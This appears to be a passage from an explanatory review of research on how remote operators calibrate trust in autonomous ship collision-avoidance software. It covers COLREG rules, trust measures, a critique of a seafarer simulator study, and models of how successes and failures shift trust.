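# Calibrating remote operators' trust in autonomous ship navigation

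## The remote operator's task and the meaning of calibrated trust

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can operate, to some degree, without human action. Its autonomous navigation system is the software that plans and steers its course, including manoeuvres to avoid other ships. Whether or not the ship carries a crew, a remote operator may supervise it from a remote operation centre on land. The operator watches one or more ships on screens and can take control of them.

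The arrangement is safe only if the operator leaves the software alone when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem as "trust in automation" since the 1980s, mostly in factories, power stations and aircraft. Research on ships began later. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions*, searched two databases for work on trust and autonomous ships up to May 2024 and found 28 records in one and 16 in the other. When they mapped how often the themes of the wider literature occur together, they saw a gap around trust, especially in its connection to safety.

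### A crossing encounter, seen from shore

A coastal container ship with an empty bridge might be heading due north at 12 knots while a second ship, 5.7 nautical miles off its starboard (right-hand) bow, heads due west at the same speed. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in 20 minutes. The long-established warning sign is that the other ship stays at the same compass bearing, here 45 degrees, while the distance shrinks.

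Under the international rules for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs), when two power-driven vessels cross with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard side is the "give-way" vessel. It must take early and substantial action to keep well clear and, if circumstances allow, must not cross ahead of the other. It usually makes a large turn to starboard and passes behind the other ship. The other ship is the "stand-on" vessel, which must hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be. The stand-on vessel may act once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, and it must act when the give-way vessel can no longer avert the collision alone. These roles apply only when the ships are in sight of one another, and a separate rule covers fog.

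Here the container ship must give way. If its software turns it 40 degrees to starboard 12 minutes before the collision would happen, the two ships pass about 1.2 nautical miles apart. If it makes the same turn only 4 minutes before, they pass about 0.4 nautical miles apart. This assumes the ship responds to the rudder immediately. Sailors call the gap between the ships at their nearest the distance at the closest point of approach, and much of collision avoidance is keeping it large.

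A remote operator watching this encounter sees the ship still heading north with 15 minutes to go. The software may have detected the other vessel and be due to turn in three minutes, or it may not have detected it. The two cases look the same on the chart. If the operator ends up having to make the turn, each minute of waiting reduces the clearance by about a tenth of a mile. But an operator who takes over at once may interrupt a good manoeuvre, make a worse one by hand, or neglect another ship on the next screen. Nearly every experiment on trust in ship navigation involves some version of this decision.

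Regulators already assume that remote operators can oversee an autonomous ship and take over when needed. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which took effect on 1 July but is not yet mandatory. Under the code, remote operators should be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions where appropriate, and override it. They should "always be able and prepared to take over". The means of override should be simple, independent of the system, and immediate in effect. A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times but may be ashore.

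The remote operator's daily work is mostly watching. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) separates remote control, in which the operator steers the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors and steps in when needed. Trust matters most under supervision, because the operator leaves the navigation to the autonomous system. *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness, July 2026) describes how the research project SEAMLESS arranges supervision. In normal operation the shore crew sees only the most critical information, so it can follow several ships at once. When a ship runs into difficulty, the crew gets an alert and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships need help at the same time, another crew takes some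 of them.

This spares operators long periods of watching empty sea. It also means that an operator may have only minutes to understand a crossing situation that an officer on the bridge would have been following for half an hour. Takeovers in automated ships often take longer than expected, according to a 2024 analysis by Shyshova and colleagues that Song and colleagues summarise. The alert also comes only if the software has detected a difficulty, so a navigation system that has missed the other vessel will not raise an alert about it.

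### Degrees of autonomy and today's shore centres

Many papers on this subject place their ship on a four-step scale that IMO drew up for a review of its treaties. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* gives the steps as follows:

1. Degree one: a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers aboard operate it, though some functions may run by themselves and at times unsupervised.
2. Degree two: a remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard who can take over.
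3. Degree three: a remotely controlled ship with no seafarers aboard.
4. Degree four: a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The container ship in the example fits none of these degrees neatly. Its software steers, as at degree four, but a person ashore supervises it, and Zhang and colleagues point out that people still monitor from shore even at the top of the scale. The new Code drops the scale and works function by function. *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy* (Shahbakhsh, 2026) explains that one function on a ship can be autonomous while a person ashore operates another, and that the split can change during a voyage with traffic, weather or the quality of the data link. This description is better for research on trust, since an operator may have good reason to trust the software with route-keeping and much less reason to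 trust it with a crowded port approach.

Several small survey craft sail in 2026 with nobody aboard and a crew ashore. The Norwegian company Reach Subsea has two, one in the North Sea and one in Australian waters (Fenstad, 2026, *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*). *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (MarineLink, 2026) describes a new centre for uncrewed vessels that survey cable routes, where certified master mariners keep continuous watch. Cargo ships and ferries are at an earlier stage. In Japan, four vessels passed inspection as autonomous ships between December 2025 and March 2026, supported by one fixed and one mobile shore centre, according to The Nippon Foundation (2026), which funds the project. On 27 March the fixed centre supported two of the ships at once, a container ship docking in Tokyo and a ferry in the Seto Inland Sea (nippon.com,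 *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*). In Norway, the company Massterly went from one ship per shore operator in July 2025 to a trial with three in February 2026 (WorkBoat365, *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*). Bridge teams were still aboard, and the job that moved ashore is the chief engineer's, as Kongsberg Maritime, one of Massterly's two parent companies, said when it launched the project. Most commercial AI navigation products still assist officers on a crewed bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*.

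Few people supervise a ship's collision avoidance from land, so several of the trust experiments use ship's officers on a simulated bridge, where the view and the workload differ from those ashore.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of this research uses the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Both conditions hold in the crossing encounter. The operator does not know whether the software will turn, and a failure to turn could put the operator's ship in a collision. Song and colleagues offer a narrower definition for ships, the belief that the system is capable of situational awareness and of carrying out its task appropriately. This definition leaves out vulnerability, which matters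 when judging whether people in a simulator, who face no real danger, trust the system in Lee and See's sense.

Reliance is the act of leaving the system in charge or following the manoeuvre it proposes. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for overreliance, as when a person stops monitoring a machine that needs monitoring, and "disuse" for neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. Their standard example of disuse is an alarm that someone switches off after too many false warnings. Their third term, "abuse", refers to designers automating a function without regard for the effects on the people who work with it. In ship navigation, misuse means leaving the system in charge when it is wrong, and disuse means overriding or rejecting it when it is right.

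Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capability and distrust when trust falls short. They also describe resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. For example, navigation software might handle large ships in open water almost perfectly but often miss small wooden boats, which reflect radar poorly. An operator who trusts it moderately everywhere may have the right level of trust on average, but too little for large ships and too much for small boats. With good calibration and good resolution, the operator's trust would match the software's performance in each situation.

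Even perfect calibration does not settle what to do in a particular encounter. Suppose the operator correctly believes that the software gets this kind of crossing right 95 times in 100 but cannot tell which crossings are the other five. Let p be the probability that the system is wrong, L the loss if the operator leaves a wrong system in charge, and k the cost of an unneeded override. Assuming that an override always cures the problem, overriding is the better bet when

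p × L > (1 − p) × k, that is, when p > k / (k + L).

If a collision is 99 times as bad as an unneeded override, an operator should override whenever the chance that the system will fail to avoid a collision is above 1 per cent. Well-founded 95 per cent trust leaves a 5 per cent chance of failure, so the operator should override every time or, more sensibly, look for evidence about this particular ship. It can therefore be reasonable to trust a system highly and rely on it little.

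Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Self-confidence also has an influence. Lee and Moray (1994), in *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and found that they tended to hand it to the automatic controller when they trusted the controller more than their own manual control. A veteran captain and a recent graduate could thus trust the same navigation software equally but rely on it to different degrees. Workload matters too, since an operator with three ships and two alarms may leave a system they distrust in charge because they have no attention to spare. So do company rules. If the standing order is to pass no closer than one mile, an operator will override a plan with a gap of 0.8 miles whatever they think of the software. Researchers can therefore be wrong to interpret a lack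 of intervention as a sign of trust.

### Where trust comes from

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in Automation*, drew on 127 studies to examine why people differ in how much they trust the same machine. They grouped the factors into three layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, so some remote operators will start out warier than others. Hoff and Bashir tie it to culture, age, gender and personality. It changes slowly if at all, and an experimenter can treat it as fixed during a simulator session of an hour or two.

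Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment. These include external factors, such as task difficulty, workload and perceived risk, and internal ones, such as the operator's self-confidence, expertise, mood and available attention. An operator may trust the software on a clear afternoon with one ship to watch, yet doubt the same software at four in the morning in a traffic lane.

Learned trust is based on what a person knows about the system. Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial trust, formed before use from reputation, training and experience with similar machines, and dynamic trust, which changes during use as the person watches the system perform. They also include the role of design, since the display affects what an operator can learn from the system's performance. Learned trust is the layer that a shipping company can most easily influence, through training, the display,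 and the record of successes and failures that operators see or hear about. Most simulator experiments also manipulate this layer. To isolate it, an experimenter has to hold the situation constant and either assign participants to groups at random or compare each person with themselves, so that differences in disposition are not mistaken for effects of the system.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

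Because trust is an attitude, the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. The most common instrument is a 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) introduced in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, had others rate the words and compare them in pairs, and wrote the items from the resulting clusters. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 7. Seven items express trust (e.g. the system is reliable) and five express distrust (e.g. the respondent is wary of the system). Researchers usually reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all twelve.

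The items were written for automated systems of every kind, so a navigating officer has to decide whether collision-avoidance software "has integrity" or is deceptive. The scale also takes a minute or two to fill in, so experimenters tend to give it before and after a run, and an average taken at the end does not show when trust dropped. Many studies therefore use a single item, such as a rating of current trust from 0 to 100, which participants give every minute or so while the ship is under way. These ratings show how trust rises and falls, but they are noisier, the repeated question reminds participants that they are meant to be thinking about trust, and researchers cannot tell from the ratings whether the doubt concerns the sensors, the plan or the data link.

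A score of 5.2 out of 7 on either kind of rating is not on the same scale as a system's success rate, so it cannot by itself show that trust is calibrated. Ratings can show that trust rose after a success, or that people trust one version of a system more than another. To assess calibration, researchers also need to collect ratings for systems or situations of known, differing quality and check whether the ratings follow that quality.

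Behavioural measures relate more closely to safety. Researchers record whether and when participants take control, how quickly they respond to an alert, and how often they check the system against other sources, for example by opening the radar picture or looking out of the simulated window. Eye-tracking cameras can count those glances. These data measure reliance directly, and participants cannot easily distort them to please the experimenter, but they do not show the reasons for the behaviour. A participant who leaves the software in charge may trust it, may have failed to notice the other ship, or may assume that the experimenter would not let the ship hit anything. Nor does checking necessarily indicate distrust, since a careful officer also checks systems they trust.

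Researchers also use bodily signals to study trust, including heart rate, skin conductance, pupil size and brain activity. Zhang and colleagues include two brain measures among the tools for this field, electroencephalography, which records electrical activity at the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to track changes in blood oxygen in the outer brain. Bodily signals can be recorded continuously without interrupting the task, but none of them is specific to trust. A racing heart can come from distrust of the software, a heavy workload or the other ship getting close, and all three tend to occur together in a crossing encounter. For now, these signals are most useful alongside ratings and behaviour, as a hint about when something changed. Testing whether ratings predict behaviour requires both kinds of data from the same participants.

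### Scoring interventions

To judge whether an operator was right to rely on the system, a researcher needs to know whether the system needed correcting in each encounter. Combining this with whether the operator intervened gives four possible outcomes.

| | Operator intervened in time | Operator did not intervene in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention needed** | hit (H) | miss (M): overreliance |
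| **Intervention not needed** | false alarm (F): disuse | correct reliance (C) |

Three scores follow from the counts in the cells:

sensitivity = H / (H + M)

specificity = C / (C + F)

accuracy = (H + C) / (H + M + F + C)

Sensitivity is the share of cases needing intervention in which the operator intervened in time. Specificity is the share of cases not needing intervention in which the operator left the system alone. Lee and See use "specificity" in an unrelated sense, to mean how far a person's trust attaches to a particular part of a system, or to its state at a particular moment, rather than to the whole system.

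Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone. An operator who takes control in every encounter never misses one that needed it, so M is 0 and sensitivity is H / H = 1, but also never leaves a working system alone, so C is 0 and specificity is 0. An operator who never takes control has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. Someone who intervenes at random in 30 per cent of encounters has an expected sensitivity of 0.3 and an expected specificity of 0.7, which add up to 1, as they would for any other rate of guessing. Only a sum reliably above 1 is evidence that the operator can tell good manoeuvres from bad ones. The sum therefore separates the ability to pick the right moment from the readiness to step in, which an intervention count alone would mix up.

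Accuracy can be misleading because it depends on how often the system fails. If a share n of encounters needs an intervention, then accuracy = n × sensitivity + (1 − n) × specificity. If the software errs in 5 per cent of encounters, an operator who never intervenes is 95 per cent accurate but misses every dangerous case. Experimenters often make failures far more common than they would be at sea, because otherwise they would wait days for one, so accuracy figures from these studies do not carry over to a real watch.

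The table also depends on what counts as "needed" and "in time". The COLREGs require early action and keeping well clear but give no figure for either, so researchers have to set a threshold, such as a minimum passing distance, or ask experienced captains to judge each case. Two sensible panels could put the same late turn in different rows. An operator who takes over in time but then turns the wrong way still counts as a hit unless the researchers also score the manoeuvre. When each participant meets only one failure, as in short simulator sessions, individual sensitivity can only be 0 or 1, so the score describes the group and gives very little information about any one operator.

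## Trust ratings during a successful collision avoidance

The simplest way to study trust in a self-navigating ship is to have people rate their trust as the ship handles an encounter, without letting them intervene. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) showed 26 seafarers four versions of one crossing and asked them to rate their trust at five stages of each. The ship avoided the collision every time, so the results concern trust in a system that succeeds. Other researchers have studied how trust changes when the system fails, or have let participants take control.

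### Four versions of one crossing

The participants were four captains, eighteen officers and four pilots, aged 29 to 55, and half had more than eight years at sea. They judged the ship from the bridge of a ship-handling simulator with radar and an electronic chart, not from a remote operation centre. Before each run, the experimenters told them that the ship was a MASS, but a hidden, experienced operator steered it according to a script. The ratings therefore reflect reactions to a ship's track and the label "autonomous", not to navigation software.

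The ship was a 225-metre bulk carrier heading east at 10.5 knots. A 190-metre container ship approached from its starboard side, heading north at 12 knots, and held its course and speed throughout. The bulk carrier had to give way.

In the first phase, each participant watched the bulk carrier turn to starboard in one run and to port in the other, both at "standard" timing. In the second phase, it turned to starboard both times, once early and once at the last feasible moment, which Song and colleagues call "imminent". Half the participants saw each pair in the opposite order. The article defines the timings only in words, but the lead author's doctoral thesis, Song (2025), *Human-MASS Interaction in Decision-Making for Safety and Efficiency*, gives the distance at which each turn began. The last two columns below are estimates from the ships' speeds, assuming an exact collision course and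 an instant turn of 40 degrees. The turns in the simulator may have been larger.

| Condition | Distance when the turn began (nautical miles) | Time left before collision (minutes) | Gap after a 40-degree turn (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, to starboard | 2 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| Standard, to starboard | 1 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Standard, to port | 1 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Imminent, to starboard | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.15 |

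After each run, the participants filled in an online questionnaire. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 for the start, routine sailing, the moment the ship began to avoid the other ship, the manoeuvre and the end. They also answered five questions about how much they could count on the ship, how predictable it was, how closely it behaved like a well-trained human, how strongly they believed it could handle all collision situations, and how unsafe they had felt.

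Song and colleagues describe parts of this method inconsistently. One table lists two groups of 20 in each phase, or 40 people, but the text and every percentage in it fit 26. According to the methods section, participants did runs on the simulator, but according to the discussion they rated "simulated navigation videos" inside the questionnaire. The stated session length of about 30 minutes suggests videos, or at least shortened runs, because four real-time runs from two miles out would take nearly half an hour under the table's assumptions, leaving no time for a briefing or questions. Someone watching a clip cannot change the radar range or look for the other ship through the window, and probably feels less exposed than someone standing on a simulated bridge.

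### A small dip during the manoeuvre

Mean trust at the five stages lay between 3.62 and 3.94. It rose slightly from the outset to routine sailing, fell when the ship began its avoiding action, fell a little further during the manoeuvre and partly recovered at the end. Song and colleagues compared each of the first two stages with each of the two manoeuvring stages and found p-values between 0.01 and 0.036. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were really none.)

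Song and colleagues call the fall in trust "sharp", but the average ratings differ by at most 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. The standard deviation was about 1.5, so the dip is roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Five stages also make ten possible pairs, and they do not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by ten, and none of the four p-values is below the resulting 0.005. They also report no test for the recovery at the end or for their statement that final trust stayed below initial trust. The single test for any difference among the stages gave p = 0.024, so there probably was a dip, but a small one.

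Average trust was just under the midpoint of the scale even before the ship did anything. In *increased autonomy of maritime transport*, a presentation from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, 6,987 seafarers rated their agreement with statements such as that autonomous vessels will make seafaring safer at an average of 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the participants in the simulator study also seem to have been somewhat sceptical from the start.

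### Why the mixed model matters

If everyone completed all four runs, each person gave 20 stage ratings, and ratings from the same person tend to be alike. An analysis that treated all 520 as independent would overstate the evidence. Song and colleagues therefore used a linear mixed model, which splits every rating into parts:

rating = overall average + fixed effects + personal offset + remainder

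The fixed effects are the influences that the researchers want to estimate for the whole group, which here are the stage, the condition, and the person's age, experience, rank and type of ship. The personal offset is how much higher or lower one participant rates, across all the runs, than the fixed effects predict. The remainder is the part of each rating that the fixed effects and the personal offset don't account for.

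The fixed effects explained 33.8 per cent of the variance in the ratings. The personal offsets explained another 43.3 per cent, about two-thirds of the remainder, bringing the total to 77.1 per cent.

The 33.8 per cent includes the effect of the participants' backgrounds, so it does not measure how much the ship's behaviour affected trust. Going by the raw means, differences between the five stages can account for little more than 1 per cent of the variance. With four background variables and only 26 participants, some of the rest will be due to chance.

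A large personal offset could reflect what Hoff and Bashir call dispositional trust. It could equally reflect how each officer uses rating scales, so that one officer's 5 means the same as another's 3. A single session cannot distinguish the two explanations. In either case, who gave a rating predicts it much better than the stage of the encounter does, and a company that compared its remote operators by raw trust scores would mostly be comparing their personal offsets.

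The model also linked the shape of the dip to participants' background. Trust fell most among those under 30 and stayed steadier among those over 40. Participants with less than five years' experience kept a high, stable level of trust, while those with more than eight years started lower and drifted down. These groups are tiny, with only five people who had less than five years at sea and three who came from special-purpose ships. Since the youngest participant was 29, the "under 30" group contains only 29-year-olds. The least experienced held steady while the youngest lost the most trust, which is odd because the two groups would be expected to overlap. Song and colleagues treat these differences as supplementary, and they are too weak a basis for designing operator training.

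### Danger, conduct and hindsight

Song and colleagues attribute the dip to closer scrutiny, with observers noticing the ship's limitations once it starts to manoeuvre. If so, the dip should be deeper in the runs where the ship did something questionable. But in the model, the pattern over the stages did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.725), and Song writes in the thesis that trust fell "regardless of evasive strategies".

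A simpler explanation is that people report less trust when two large ships draw close, whoever is steering. The dip would then be a response to the risk of the situation and reveal little about how observers judge the system. Showing the same four tracks to another group of seafarers, and telling them that an officer was at the helm, could have tested whether their ratings dip as well.

The same p-value also makes the stage ratings harder to interpret. Condition did affect trust overall (p = 0.002). If it affected all five stages about equally, then participants gave lower ratings in the worse runs even for the stages before the ship had turned, when the port and starboard runs still looked the same. That would make no sense in live ratings, but it does in ratings given afterwards, since someone who has just watched a ship turn the wrong way may well remember having had doubts from the start.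 The five scores may therefore partly reflect a single judgement of the whole run. Ratings for the start of the avoiding action and for the manoeuvre correlated at 0.90, which also suggests that participants hardly distinguished these two stages.

With 26 people, the test could easily have missed a real difference in shape, so p = 0.725 does not establish that the patterns were the same. Even so, the five ratings are weak evidence about how trust changes minute by minute. Ratings taken during the run would have been stronger.

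Participants watched the ship without steering it. Song and colleagues say this mirrors work in a remote operation centre, which is a fair description of the screen time, but a remote operator also has to decide whether to take over, and the participants did not. They also had nothing to lose, so the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust was missing. By the fourth run, each participant had seen three successful collision avoidances, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have come to take safety for granted.

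### The turn to port

The best-supported result is that participants trusted the ship more when it made a standard turn to starboard than when it made one to port (p < 0.001). Both turns began at the same distance and belonged to the same phase, and each participant rated both. Both also avoided the collision, so participants were not judging by outcome alone.

Song and colleagues treat the port turn as a breach of the COLREGs. This is reasonable because a moderate turn to port in this encounter takes the bulk carrier across the container ship's bow, which a give-way vessel must avoid if it can. However, NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026) does not explicitly forbid this turn.

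Lower trust after such a turn is sensible. Officers on other ships use the rules to predict what a vessel will do, and a ship that avoids a collision by turning unexpectedly may next time meet an officer who has already acted on the expected turn. The ratings followed the quality of the manoeuvre, which is a sign of resolution in Lee and See's terms and the best evidence in the experiment that trust responds to what the system does.

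It is harder to say exactly what the participants disliked. The port turn broke with normal practice, but it also sent the ship in front of a faster vessel, which looks alarming whatever the rules require. A cleaner test would use an encounter in which the rule-following manoeuvre is not also the more comfortable one to watch. The simulator study *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems* looked at the other side of the encounter, with navigators steering their own ship and meeting another vessel. All of them thought the other vessel was breaking the rules, and in interviews they widely expressed low trust in it. This gives some support to the idea that rule-breaking lowers trust, but the rule-breaking and the danger again occurred together.

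### Early and late turns

According to the article's abstract, "overly early or imminent actions reduced trust". The evidence for this is much weaker than for the port turn. Song and colleagues infer the timing effect from a plot of the mean for each condition. The only significance test they report between individual conditions compares starboard with port, not early or imminent action with standard timing.

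The design also confounds the timing of the turn with the order of the phases. The standard turns always came in the first phase and the early and imminent turns always in the second. Song and colleagues checked for order effects only between the two runs within a phase. By the second phase, every participant had already watched the ship turn to port and had got used to the set-up, so a difference between phases could come from that experience instead of the timing.

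Whether the "early" turn was early depends on how a close-quarters situation is defined. The COLREGs advise ships to turn in good time to avoid one, but do not define the term. *Enhancing Collision Prevention Between Ships in a Close-Quarters Situation* (2025), from the University of Rijeka, collects several attempts at a definition. In a standard handbook, the situation starts at about one nautical mile for ships in sight of one another. A French study of traffic off Ushant counted encounters in which the ships would pass within half a mile in ten minutes or less. The "standard" turn began just as the ships entered a close-quarters situation by the handbook's measure, and even the "early" turn began inside one by the French time limit.

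CHIRP, a British charity that collects confidential safety reports from seafarers, describes a passing distance of at least two nautical miles in open water as widely accepted good practice. A 40-degree turn at the "early" distance would have the ships pass about 0.6 nautical miles apart. Many mariners would have called that turn late, so if trust really was lower in the early run, turning too early is an odd explanation.

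Song defends the chosen distances by writing that they came from consultations with experts and that experienced mariners validated them as typical points of judgement for this encounter. That may be right for this group, but seafarers differ. *MASS, COLREG, and technologies* reports bridge-simulator tests of collision-avoidance algorithms in which the main obstacle was the subjectivity of the rules and the variety of ways in which seafarers avoid collisions. If one participant thinks a turn came too soon and another thinks it came too late, averaging their ratings reveals little about either. This experiment does not show that timing affects trust. The hypothesis remains plausible, and the imminent turn, with under two minutes to spare, is the more likely of the two to have lowered trust.

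### Competence and safety as separate factors

Song and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on the five additional questions, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together and treats each group as reflecting one underlying attitude. They found two factors. The first, which they named system competence, combined the questions about dependability, predictability, human likeness and future performance, and explained 67.6 per cent of the variance. The second consisted only of the question about safety and explained another 20.6 per cent. Competence correlated moderately with trust ratings at all five stages (0.51 to 0.64), while safety correlated only with initial trust. Song and colleagues conclude that observers judge a ship's competence and the safety of the situation separately.

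A more mundane explanation is the wording of the safety question, which asked how *unsafe* the participant had felt, while the other four questions were worded positively. Reverse-worded questions often form a separate factor because some respondents overlook the reversal. The size of the factor also supports this explanation. Each of the five equally weighted questions contributes a fifth of the total variance, so a question unrelated to the other four would produce a factor explaining 20 per cent, close to the observed 20.6 per cent.

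So the second factor may reflect a real attitude or a badly understood question. Distinguishing the two would take several safety questions, some worded positively and some negatively. The first factor includes a question about how closely the ship behaved like a well-trained human operator, even though a human operator was steering it.

### The Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Song and colleagues sorted the trust ratings into low (1–2), medium (3–5) and high (6–7) and linked the five stages in a chain, so trust at each stage depends on trust at the one before. Age, experience and type of ship point to initial trust. The direction and timing of the turn point to trust at the third stage, when the ship begins its avoiding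 action. Competence and safety point to final trust.

To make a prediction, one fixes the direction and timing and works along the chain. For the third stage:

P(stage 3 high) = sum over low, medium and high of P(stage 3 high | stage 2 level, direction, timing) × P(stage 2 level)

The result feeds into the fourth stage in the same way. In the network's output for the avoiding manoeuvre, the standard starboard turn has the largest share of high trust, at 28 per cent, and the port turn has the largest share of low trust, at 33 per cent. Medium trust has the largest share for every turn and peaks at 60 per cent for the early starboard turn. By the end of the encounter, the early turn has 64 per cent medium trust, and the port turn still has 27 per cent low trust.

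Song and colleagues conclude from this that all three starboard timings are favourable, and they say this agrees with their hypothesis about timing. But they had hypothesised that early and imminent turns lower trust. The network's clearest contrast is between starboard and port, which had already appeared in the mixed model.

These predictions restate the 26 participants' ratings, weighted to resemble the wider profession, so they are forecasts only in a loose sense. The network gives people over 40 a weight of 55 per cent, for example, although most participants were between 30 and 35. Twenty-eight per cent of 26 participants is about seven people.

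The network's arrows also rest on assumptions. Direction and timing enter at the third stage, so the network rules out any effect of the manoeuvre on the ratings for the first two. That would be correct for trust measured live, but the mixed model found no evidence that the effect of condition differed between stages. Song and colleagues also varied the network's probabilities by 30 per cent and found that high competence changed final trust the most, which they take as a reason for designers to put competence first. But the competence score comes from questions about dependability and predictability that the same people answered on the same form as the trust ratings. A strong link was therefore almost certain, and the arrow could just as well run from trust to competence.

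Such a network would be useful to a remote operation centre if it could forecast how a new operator would react to a manoeuvre, and above all whether that operator would take control. Song and colleagues leave to future research validation in real operations and supervision in which operators can intervene.

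## How a record of successes and failures changes trust

Song and colleagues measured a small dip in trust within a single successful encounter. Over a few months, a remote operator may see the software handle hundreds of encounters well and a handful badly, for example when it turns too late or the sensors miss a fishing boat. After a real failure, an operator could treat the system differently for weeks.

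### The loop between trust and control

A rating taken once, at the end of a session, gives what Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call a "snapshot" view of trust. Following its movement is harder than taking more ratings, because trust affects what operators do, and what they do affects what they see next. Gao, Clare and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modelled this loop for a person supervising several search-and-rescue robots. Applied to a ship, it runs as follows:

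1. The operator watches the software handle an encounter and judges how well it did.
2. That judgement raises or lowers the operator's trust.
3. The operator adjusts control, either leaving the software alone for longer or taking over sooner.
4. The change in control affects how the next encounter goes, and the operator judges again.

In the simulated rescue mission behind the model, operators took manual control when they lost trust in the software that directed the robots. Those who rarely took control performed worst, while those who took it most often reported a higher workload and performed no better than those who took it moderately often.

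The loop can also keep an operator from regaining trust. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) treats reliance as a chain of decisions in which earlier choices alter later events. Suppose an operator who has lost some trust takes over 14 minutes before a possible collision and turns the ship safely. The software would have turned correctly at 12 minutes, but the operator never sees it do so, and the encounter does nothing to restore trust. An operator who always takes over early gets no new evidence about the software, so the distrust can outlast its cause. A remote operation centre could reduce the problem by replaying the encounter afterwards with the software's planned manoeuvre.

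### A malfunction on a supervised ship

Gao, Clare and colleagues built their model with system dynamics, a method that treats a quantity such as trust as a level, like the water in a tank, with flows in and out. The flows depend on that level and others in the model, and a computer calculates step by step how they all change together. Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, applied the same method to people who supervise autonomous ships. In the doctoral thesis *Modeling Perspective on Human-Automation Interaction (HAI)*, Poornikoo (2024) argues for simulation because studying how people interact with automation on real ships is dangerous, expensive and often impractical.

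In models of this kind, an operator's trust changes through two loops, which Guo and Yang trace to an earlier study by Manzey and colleagues. Successes drive a positive loop that raises trust, and failures drive a stronger negative loop that lowers it. After a failure, further successes rebuild trust through the positive loop, but slowly, because each one raises trust by less than the failure lowered it.

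In Poornikoo and colleagues' simulations, trust depended heavily on the operator's initial trust and on whether the operator's initial expectations matched the system's performance. An early fault damaged trust more than an equally large fault later.

An experiment then tested one part of the model. Thirty people supervised autonomous ships and experienced a malfunction. Afterwards, their trust and their estimate of the system's reliability fell significantly, and they monitored the system differently.

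Poornikoo and colleagues conclude that the results validated the model. The experiment gives direct evidence, from ship supervision instead of drones or factories, that a malfunction affects both what people report and how they monitor. It is a much weaker test of the model, because nearly any theory of trust predicts a drop after a malfunction, including theories without feedback loops. The model's more distinctive prediction is about timing, and testing it would take groups that experience the same fault at different points in an otherwise identical session.

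If the prediction holds, a fault would harm new remote operators' trust the most, and a centre introducing new software would do well to use it only in easy waters for the first few weeks. But an operator who sees only easy successes may come to expect too much of the software.

### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang offer the simplest mathematical account of the same process. They represent trust as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and describe it with a Beta distribution, a curve over that range whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. A larger α moves the curve towards 1 and a larger β moves it towards 0. The more the two add up to, the narrower the curve. The model's prediction of a person's trust is the mean of the curve:

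predicted trust = α / (α + β)

After each task, one of the two numbers grows:

success: α increases by the success weight

failure: β increases by the failure weight

The model therefore describes each person with four numbers: the starting values of α and β, and the weights on successes and failures. Someone who begins optimistic has a large α relative to β, and someone who loses a lot of trust after a failure has a large failure weight.

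For example, a remote operator might start at α = 2 and β = 2, with a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 4.

| Point in the record | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 10 successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| After 1 failure | 12 | 6 | 0.67 |
| After 24 more successes | 36 | 6 | 0.86 |
| After a second failure | 36 | 10 | 0.78 |

The first failure lowers the operator's trust by 0.19, while one more success at the same point would have raised it by only 0.01. The difference comes partly from the weights and partly from how high trust already was. If successes and failures both had a weight of 1, the failure would still have lowered trust by 0.06, because trust had more room to fall than to rise.

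The length of the recovery follows from the condition that α / β must return to its old value:

successes needed = (α / β before the failure) × (failure weight / success weight)

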